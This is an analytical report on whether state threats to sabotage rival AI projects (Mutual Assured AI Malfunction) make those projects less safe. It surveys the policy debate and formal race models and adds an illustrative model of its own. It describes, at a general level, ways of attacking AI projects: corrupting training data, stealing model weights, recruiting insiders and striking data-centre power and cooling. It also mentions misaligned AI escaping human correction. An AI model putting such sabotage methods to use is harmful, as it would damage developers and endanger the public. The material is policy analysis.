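# Do threats to sabotage rival AI projects make those projects less safe?

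## How a sabotage threat against an AI project works

A sabotage threat is a state's standing threat, open or implied, to disrupt a rival state's artificial intelligence (AI) project by cyber, covert or military means. It is a form of deterrence, in which the threatening state hopes its rival will hold back rather than lose what it has built. Strategists who favour such threats mainly want to stop any one country from reaching superintelligence alone. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains. These strategists also expect the threats to improve safety, because a project that stops short of superintelligence cannot lose control of a superintelligent system.

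Instead of holding back, a targeted state can speed up, skip safety tests, spread its models across less secure sites or hand the work to a secret military programme. Any of these might make a disaster more likely than it was before the threat.

### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project tries to build a system at least as capable as the best in existence. Its most visible part is the data centre, a building or campus that houses specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and their cooling and power equipment. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, estimates that some training clusters have more than 100,000 GPUs and expects a single training run to need as much as a gigawatt, enough for a city. A site that uses that much power is hard to hide and very hard to move. Its substations and chillers mostly stand in the open,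 as does the nearby power plant. Drones can reach such sites, as they did when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

An attacker can tamper with chips and other hardware in their long supply chain, well before anyone switches the machines on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that some components could carry Chinese trojan horses, meaning hidden malicious functions, into American data centres.

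The next stage is the training run, the weeks or months in which the chips feed data through the model and adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. An attacker can spoil a run without stopping it, by corrupting the data or causing small faults that waste the time and leave a weak model. The developer may never learn whether the cause was sabotage or a bug.

Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that lets whoever holds it run the model. Deleting the file achieves little if copies exist elsewhere, but stealing it gives a rival the finished model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that private companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help.

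Finally, a foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail a project's staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes how Chinese intelligence uses family and financial ties to do this, as well as cyber and physical security gaps at leading American developers that a competent adversary could exploit.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the attacker hits. Engineers can repair a substation, but tens of thousands of advanced chips are slow to replace. The researchers' knowledge survives almost any attack except one on the researchers themselves.

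### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its best-known part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening preventive sabotage. The paper also urges states to strengthen their economies and militaries through AI and to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors.

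Their case for MAIM starts with a state that watches a rival close in on superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system it builds, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it. The usual explanation of how this would happen is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Everyone would then be in danger, including the watching state. Or the rival may succeed and have a system that lets it dominate everyone else. The watching state loses either way, so it has reason to act before the outcome is known. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME article for general readers, calls a nation on the cusp of superintelligence a national security emergency for its rivals.

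The greatest worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A state that starts this process might get so far ahead within months that its rivals have no time to respond.

MAIM is a forecast as well as a piece of advice. The authors argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that mutual vulnerability therefore already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They expect a state that wants to stop a rival to climb an escalation ladder:

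1. Espionage. Intelligence services find out what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattack. Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the damage is plain to see.
4. Missile strikes on the data centres. The authors think these probably unnecessary, because the lower steps should do the job.
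5. Wider war, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

If every superpower knows that its rivals can climb this ladder, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a stalemate. No state would dare sprint to superintelligence, so it would arrive later, many of the ways of losing control of it would never come up, and nobody would gain a monopoly. The stalemate would not need a treaty, only states that understand their situation. To maintain it, the paper recommends that governments make the ladder known in advance, develop cyber tools good enough that nobody resorts to missiles, put large data centres far from cities, and separate destabilizing projects from ordinary commercial use.

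The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower would suffer ruinous retaliation if it struck first. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, and it is most stable when each side's weapons can survive one. MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it is finished, so it works only while the project remains vulnerable. This difference matters for safety because protecting a data centre by building it under a mountain makes MAIM less stable, whereas hiding missile submarines makes nuclear deterrence more stable. Critics have strongly challenged the nuclear analogy, and MAIM's proponents have responded.

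### A threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much Cold War thinking about deterrence, studied threats that would ruin the state that carried them out. Moscow would hardly believe an American president who threatened to start a nuclear war over Berlin. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that the president could instead create a situation in which war might happen, for instance by stationing troops where a skirmish could spread, and leave the Soviet Union to decide how long to live with the risk. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. The other side cannot dismiss it as a bluff because the threatener does not fully control whether the disaster happens.

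Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values finishing superintelligence first at 100, a crippling attack at minus 100 and a negotiated stop at 40. If the chance of an attack is p, the expected value of carrying on is 100(1 − p) − 100p, or 100 − 200p, which falls below 40 once p passes 0.3. The threatening state therefore only has to convince its rival that the risk of an attack is above 30%, not that an attack is certain.

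The targeted state can lower p, though. Suppose it cuts the risk from 40% to 20% by burying its data centre or finishing sooner. Carrying on is now worth 60. The threat hasn't stopped the project, but it has changed how the state runs it, possibly for the worse.

A sabotage threat against an AI project leaves something to chance whether or not the threatening state wants it to, partly because it is difficult to draw a red line, the act by the targeted state that would trigger an attack. The red line might be a training run above some size, the start of an intelligence recursion, or a model's ability to do some dangerous thing. No government has publicly drawn one. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level over a wide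 variety of tasks, may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable". If so, a state could not easily tie a threat to AGI's arrival, because nobody could date it.

Poor visibility adds to the uncertainty. Satellite images show buildings and power lines but not what the chips compute, and the same cluster may be used to train a new model one week and to serve customers the next. The threatening state may therefore strike a project that was nowhere near the line, or miss one that crossed it months ago. The targeted state may mistake an ordinary hardware failure for an attack.

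The effect of an attack is also doubtful. Destroying a data centre leaves the staff, their methods and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so it delays the project for an unknown length of time. In the nuclear case Schelling described, the uncertainty was about whether war would start, and hardly at all about whether the bombs would work. A show of resolve may persuade a rival who doubts that the threatener would attack, but not one who expects its bunker to withstand the attack.

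### How far the idea has travelled

None of this is declared policy, but the idea has spread beyond one paper. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that talk of bombing data centres, which he calls irresponsible, has reached war colleges, military journals and Silicon Valley and is taking hold in capitals around the world. CNAS (2025) described a debate ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for such a project in 2024. It would be the kind of bid for dominance that rivals are meant to sabotage under MAIM.

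Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, is meant to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They think the all-out race to AGI is itself a serious danger to the United States, and that the belief that the first state to get there gains a lasting advantage drives it.

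Stokes's report, published on 27 August 2026, brought the subject into the general press, which made it sound more warlike than it is. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote for the technology site Futurism that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made the same claim. Stokes in fact works through what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, and declines to judge whether or when it will come. He doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of China's AI community. He also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a bearable cost. If he is right, one of the motives MAIM relies on is weaker than its proponents suppose.

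The report describes options for a "laggard state" that finds its rival ahead. Such a state could infiltrate the leader's AGI systems or launch cyberattacks on them, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bombing is the most dangerous option and carries the highest risk of escalation. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. It also recommends preparing to steal China's AGI technology and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing about AGI. TechRadar presented sabotage, which the report describes as an option, as something the United States "should" do.

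Still, the coverage had a basis for mentioning strikes. At an online event a week later, Stokes said that US agencies, including the Department of Defense, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify them.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, largely ignored the distinction between an option and a plan. It stressed CNAS's closeness to the US government, suggested that the think tank's ideas might one day become policy, and promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". The commentary is poor evidence of what Chinese planners believe, but it shows that people in a targeted state can see a think tank's list of contingencies as a threat even when no government has made one.

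### Two chains of cause and effect

The worry that sabotage threats make AI projects less safe depends on four links:

1. The targeted state believes the threat.
2. It hurries, hides the project, disperses it or centralizes it.
3. Safety work is lost.
4. Accidents become likelier.

Safety work here means the testing, alignment research, safeguards, documentation and outside review that developers do before they use a model or scale it up.

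A sabotage threat gives a project a reason to hurry. Suppose a project faces a 5% attack hazard, the chance per month that an attack stops it. It has about a 54% chance of surviving for twelve months, but if it can finish in eight, the chance rises to 66%. A state that reasons like this is racing to invulnerability, the point where an attack can no longer stop the project, and it has an incentive to skip four months of testing.

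The other reactions could do harm in different ways. Dispersal spreads computers, staff or copies of a model over many sites so that no single attack stops the work, but it also creates more places where someone could steal the weights. Secrecy excludes outside reviewers. Centralizing the project under the military may put officers in charge of decisions that safety researchers used to influence.

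At any step, the threat may fail to make the project less safe. The targeted state may not believe it. The state may respond mainly by hardening its sites, which means making them difficult to damage, and the better guards and stricter access would also make theft harder. It may make up lost time by spending more on chips instead of cutting tests. If it does drop tests, they may be ones that would have found no problems.

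A threat could instead make a project safer. The targeted state again takes the threat seriously, but concludes that it cannot hide its project or outrun an attack without too great a sacrifice. It then slows down or bargains, which gives developers more time for safety work or keeps the most dangerous systems from being built, and so makes accidents less likely. MAIM is meant to produce this outcome.

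A sabotage threat depends on assurance, the promise that a state that complies will not be attacked anyway. Without assurance, slowing down only leaves a project exposed for longer. Some proposals therefore make the threat conditional, so that the targeted state can remove it by, for example, doing its safety work where others can see it.

How a state responds to the threat depends largely on whether it finds it easier to reduce the risk of attack through speed and concealment or through restraint. It may also do both, bargaining over the programme its rival knows about while speeding up a hidden one.

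## Strategists' arguments about how a threatened state would respond

Since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, other strategists have challenged it mainly by asking how the targeted state would respond. That state has six broad options: comply by stopping or slowing its project, bargain for limits that also bind its rival, hurry to finish before an attack, hide the project, harden it, or threaten retaliation to deter an attack.

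### Stopping or bargaining

Delaney, who reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a case in which China threatens the United States, and gives several reasons to expect Washington to back down. He argues that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that the United States would still be a great power if it gave up on dominance. A China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too. American leaders could also avoid appearing to surrender by presenting an AI slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns. If China did begin attacking, he puts the chance that Washington would back down at about 60%.

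Bargaining could also go wrong. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a more sceptical article, Peter Wildeford and Delaney warn that American leaders might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, or that their opponents at home might call any negotiation a surrender to blackmail. Each government would also struggle to check that the other was keeping its side of a deal.

Within weeks of MAIM's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic objection in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that halting would be essentially as bad for a state as a successful attack, because it would lose its programme either way. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a state stopped once the chance of an attack passed 30%, because a negotiated stop was worth 40 to it. If stopping is instead worth minus 100, the same as a crippling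 attack, the state carries on unless an attack is certain.

This objection applies most strongly when a state would have to stop alone. If both sides stop, neither falls behind, and both keep the AI they already have. Attacking, unlike stopping, might also start a wider war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the fullest reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. The rival would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act and the threat as self-defence. That may be a fair moral point, but a government's response depends on how it sees the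 threat, and one that believes it is building AI for legitimate reasons is unlikely to accept a rival's claim of self-defence.

### Racing to invulnerability

A state that continues its AI project despite a sabotage threat must consider when an attack would stop working. Hackers can spoil a training run only while it is under way, and a missile can destroy a model only while the attacker knows where every copy is. Later, the developers may have hidden copies of the weights and enough chips elsewhere to run them. Their AI may also have become good enough at cyber defence to keep hackers out, or may have given the state so large a military lead that nobody would risk attacking it. The threat therefore gives the state a reason to race to become invulnerable before a rival attacks.

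The pressure is probably greatest near the end of a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume that competitors will attack its project "before it nears completion". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs nine months of development and then three months of testing before it is out of reach. The risk of attack is 1% a month during development and 15% a month during testing, because by then the rival can see how close the project is. The project has a 56% chance of finishing without being attacked. Cutting two months of development raises this only to 57%, but cutting two months of testing raises it to 78%. A state that reasoned this way would make most of its cuts in testing.

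The example assumes that testing has to happen while the project is still vulnerable. If developers can first copy the finished weights to a secret site, they can test the model there without hurrying, and the threat does little to reduce their safety work. Postponing the tests does not work during an intelligence recursion, though, because each generation of AI builds the next. If developers postpone testing an early generation, any flaws in it may have affected later generations before they test it.

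The debate therefore depends partly on forecasts of how long a recursion would last. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. A threatened state would be most tempted to dash if the recursion would last only weeks, which would also leave the least time for safety work. If it would last a year, a dash would be less likely to succeed because the rival could notice and strike.

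### Bunkers, copies and automated defences

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot escape sabotage by building underground. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, but an underground one can take three to five times as long to build, which adds several years and raises total spending to hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and would find it prohibitively difficult to enlarge the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A bunker also does little against hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

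Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that defending against every kind of sabotage would make a project much less competitive. Delaney notes that the rival may catch up while the leader hardens its sites. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that developers cannot add security late, because essential infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign chips quickly.

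These are good reasons to doubt that a state could harden its project at short notice, but they do not show that it would slow down. If a bunker takes six years to build and the state expects superintelligence in three, the bunker would come too late, and speed is one of the few protections left. The difficulty of hardening may therefore make a rush more likely. To rule out a rush, MAIM's proponents must also show that rivals would detect the project and attack it in time.

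Critics think a project could survive sabotage without a bunker. Wildeford and Delaney note that its owners could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. They also expect distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, to make AI projects less dependent on any one building.

Abecassis argues that developers would probably notice sabotage during training, because they track a model's performance closely, and could then return to the last good copy. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, which probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different types of hardware run by different organisations, and engineers could interrupt it by turning off the power. He concludes that sabotage would delay a project but not prevent it from succeeding,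 and says he has yet to see it halt AI development in a tabletop exercise.

MAIM may need only to delay superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold it off for some years, until states can build a more reliable system of inspection. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. He argues that the threatening state would probably have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Extra copies of the weights would not protect the targeted state's power grid from such attacks, so racing would make it safe only if it gained a lead large enough to deter or defeat the attacker, and it would have to keep racing until then.

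In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a frontier project could make its cyber defences very strong by using large numbers of AIs to find and fix security flaws, while better surveillance kept out spies and saboteurs. The threat of sabotage would then depend on missiles alone. They consider this dangerously unstable, partly because a state might fire at a data centre after wrongly concluding that its rival was training a powerful system there.

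They also expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make large data centres unnecessary for pushing AI beyond its current frontier, so any deterrence would be temporary. A state that expects its project to become harder to attack each year might prefer to wait rather than rush, if it believes that its rival will wait too.

To stop states from escaping the threat this way, Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying AI projects, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences. A defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests going further and threatening to attack any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. The commenter concedes that a state could get round MAIM in several attractive ways, including dispersal, concealment and a promise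 of all-out retaliation.

### Secrecy and striking first

MAIM requires each side to be able to see the other's progress, which gives each a reason to hide its own. In the AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects extreme secrecy, intensive counter-espionage and false information that makes a project look less advanced than it is. He considers such deception rational for a state that wants to avoid sabotage.

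It might also work, because spies can count chips and data centres but would find a new algorithm much harder to see. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than comparable American models and surprised senior US officials.

Arnold also describes a spiral of pre-emption. A government close to superintelligence may expect its rival to attack if it finds out, and so attack first. The rival can follow the same reasoning, which gives it another reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and inspections to reduce those dangers.

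Their answer is more convincing on misjudgement than on secrecy. Rival governments would misread each other's progress even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Developers would also keep secrets anyway to prevent theft, but fear of attack gives them another reason to hide their progress, and this may lead them to exclude outside safety reviewers too.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections, which are supposed to solve this problem. Abecassis finds this reasoning circular, because the threatening state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could avoid the circularity by threatening other assets, but he thinks that states would resist such blackmail and that any resulting openness would need very careful checking.

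### Retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States, instead of accepting MAIM, promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens them, and makes it difficult for China to judge their progress. The promise would have some precedent, since the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

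A promise of retaliation might do less harm to safety work than the other ways of resisting. If the rival believes the promise, developers can keep their schedule and their tests, and the main added danger is war. Much of that benefit would disappear if the government also hid the project, as Wildeford and Delaney's alternative requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, but this does not explain why a state would risk an attack that might bring a nuclear response. They do expect norms to change as governments grasp the dangers of superintelligence, making sabotage easier to justify. Wildeford and Delaney had described missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 have since weakened that taboo, though not for strikes on a nuclear power.

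### Where safety work comes into the argument

Most of these writers focus on whether MAIM would prevent war or a monopoly on superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney warn of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and Abecassis says that deep uncertainty could lead states to take risks pre-emptively. Neither they nor Arnold considers which tests a threatened developer would skip.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest. They argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about how to make it safe. They also borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while AI capabilities stay below the level developers can handle safely. When tests show that a project is about to cross that line, its developers have to stop. Tests are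 of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping, and a state racing to invulnerability might be in that position.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge the net effect of deterrence on the risk from misalignment unclear. They think it could give researchers more time to solve the technical problems of alignment. It could also encourage states to build AI systems for defeating a powerful adversary, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say how much deterrence would add, because states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway. But they treat deterrence as an alternative to racing. If a threat made a state race, it would bring the losses they associate with racing without the extra time they hope to gain from deterrence.

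Hendrycks and colleagues, who advocate MAIM, fear that competition would lead some leaders to accept a substantial chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

Hendrycks and Khoja give the most direct reason to think that sabotage threats could make a project safer. If rivals threaten to attack especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a state that refuses to stop may still choose a less risky method. This works only if the rivals can tell which method the project is using. Otherwise the threat could push the state toward a recursion, which may also be the fastest way to get beyond the reach of sabotage.

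Two of the RAND authors have looked for approaches that rely less on threats. Mueller co-wrote the AGI Rideout strategy, and Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

### What argument can settle

Logic can settle only part of this dispute. A threat to destroy a project will not stop a state that would lose just as much by halting, and it gives a state no reason to hurry if hurrying cannot put the project out of reach. Whether a threatened state is in either position depends on facts that cannot be deduced, such as how long a recursion takes and how soon a rival would notice it. Logic also cannot show whether a government in a hurry would save time on safety tests or elsewhere.

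Both sides make little use of history. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. They use these cases to explain why a state might attack, and say little about how people inside the targeted programmes responded.

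## Formal models of speed and safety under threat of attack

The dispute between MAIM's supporters and critics depends on how a threatened state would trade speed against safety. Economists and philosophers have modelled that trade-off since at least 2013, mostly for developers who fear a faster rival rather than an attack. These models cannot predict what a government will do, but their explicit assumptions show which conditions lead a competitor to cut safety work and which make it more cautious.

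### Taking less care to win

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, a disaster follows.

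A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its care by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its care times its enmity, e. The reduction also adds x/n to the risk of disaster, because the team wins one time in n. These two effects balance when care equals µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, each team's care is 0.5 when there are two teams, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

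Better information makes this race more dangerous. The risk rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. When both teams know both capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the lead is often small. This is a difficulty for MAIM, which requires rivals to watch each other's progress.

Sabotage could also make the race safer by removing a competitor. With the same values, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. But no team in the model expects an attack, so the model cannot show how fear of one would affect how careful teams are.

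### Whether a worse disaster makes states more careful

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when governments race, the prospect of a worse disaster may not make them take more care. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Spending longer on safety research makes a state's system more likely to be safe, with diminishing returns. The first state to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is safe, but both states suffer equally if it is unsafe.

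Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1 and each state loses 20 in a disaster. The state that deploys first expects 6 − 8 − 1 = −3. The other gets no prize and bears the same risk of disaster, so it expects −8. Each state would therefore rather go first, even at an expected loss. If each state loses 40 in a disaster instead, the figures are −11 and −16, and going first is still better by 5. The size of the disaster doesn't change this gap because each state bears the same expected loss from it whether it goes first or second. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

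The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous. If waiting led the rival to slow down too, waiting would reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan draws a similar contrast with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first survives, so the harm from war deters it.

An attack on an AI project mainly harms the state that owns it, so the harm does not cancel out between rival states. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system makes that state require a larger prize or a safer system before it deploys. A threat to attack at the moment of deployment might have a similar effect. A threat to attack at any time, including while researchers are still testing, makes waiting riskier, which pushes the state to deploy earlier.

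*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it assumes that a joint pause prevents disaster. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. A state in the model can also regard losing control as worse than losing the race.

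Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what superintelligence would require. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then imply that both states will race if they consider losing control less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and that both will pause if they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will do whatever it expects the other to do. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

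Threatening to attack any state that races would make racing less attractive, and so might bring about a pause that would not otherwise happen. Here too the model cannot test whether threats make projects less safe, because a state that races always runs the same 15% risk, however much it hurries. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state keeps developing AI but does more safety work.

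### Restraint enforced by a threat to race

In most of these models each side makes a single decision, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two AI firms change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm can advance its AI. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point there is an ongoing chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this chance may grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

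If the danger is low, both firms race. If the danger is high, racing all the time is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can keep pace with safety knowledge instead. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, and a firm that slows down alone does worse. In one worked example, a leader that slows while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

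Both firms can maintain the slower pace if each keeps pace with safety as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that at moderate levels of danger this works whenever both firms would be at least as well off keeping pace forever as racing forever. The threat to race is credible because, once one firm races, racing is the other's best reply.

They note that Hendrycks and colleagues propose using sabotage to sustain cooperation, but do not model sabotage themselves. The threat in their model is a race, which resembles a threat of sabotage with full assurance that a firm keeping to the slower pace will not be punished.

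Both kinds of threat depend on detecting a breach. A firm that can hide its internal progress can build a lead before its rival responds, and at moderate levels of danger, firms no longer keep to the slower pace once this delay is long enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar problem when stopping is permanent and each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If news of a stop travels too slowly, one stable outcome is that neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain.

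Faster detection is not always better, because when each firm doubts that its rival is rational, detecting quickly can tempt it to wait for the other to stop first.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes a race more dangerous because each team chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. Governments can respond in a contest that lasts for years, so the models of Fudenberg and Koh are probably the better guide to most of it. The final months may look more like Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to provoke a sprint near the end, when a lagging state sees that its rival is about to deploy.

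### The price of a month

In the most detailed race model, developers must give something up to delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as they advance from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits the share of their computing power used for research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. Several inputs, including the 75%, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

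At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by 0.083, yet the laboratories refuse it. Gan discounts later rewards by only 0.25% a month, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates for all three. With those two factors alone, a laboratory would accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least three times 0.25%, or 0.0075. The race for the commercial prize has to explain why they refuse a reduction as large as 0.083.

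Gan does not consider attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If a laboratory would lose everything it hoped to gain in an attack, a 3% chance of attack each month would have the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the discount rate. Multiplied by three, that is 0.09, which is more than the prize contributes. In a model like this, even a moderate threat of sabotage could be a stronger reason to hurry than the race itself.

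The amount of safety research is fixed in Gan's main model, so the laboratories can change only their speed. When Gan requires each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk in a race falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Delay helps because safety research continues during it. Without that research, a slower project could be more dangerous, because it would spend longer running systems that nobody knew how to control.

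### A model of one threatened project

No published model appears to include both sabotage and a choice of how much safety work to do. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) has the closest model of sabotage, in which groups compete for a prize while some of their own members work against them. Sabotage becomes unavoidable when it is effective enough and the saboteurs have enough to lose, but the model does not include accidents or safety effort. Hendrycks and colleagues, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue about deterrence without a formal model.

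The simple model below combines the two for a single project. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published source.

A state needs 24 months to develop its system and then does s months of safety work. Each month of delay reduces the value of the result by about 2% (r = 0.02). The monthly attack hazard is h. With no safety work, the finished system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so the probability of catastrophe is p = 0.5e^(−0.1s). The state values success at 1, a catastrophe at −1 and a stopped project at 0.

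The expected value of the project is

e^(−(r + h)(24 + s)) × (1 − 2p).

The first part shrinks with every month the project takes, because of delay and the risk of attack. The second part is the chance of success minus the chance of catastrophe, and it grows with safety work. One more month of safety work raises the second part by 0.1 × 2p and costs the state a fraction r + h of what it already has. The state does best when the two are equal:

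0.1 × 2p = (r + h)(1 − 2p).

Solving for p gives the risk that the state prefers to accept:

p* = (r + h) / [2(0.1 + r + h)].

Without a threat, the state does about 18 months of safety work, stopping when the risk from a completed system falls to p* = 0.02/0.24, or 8.3%. With an attack hazard of 3% a month, p* rises to 0.05/0.30, or 16.7%, and the state stops after about 11 months. The threat cuts safety work by seven months and doubles the risk.

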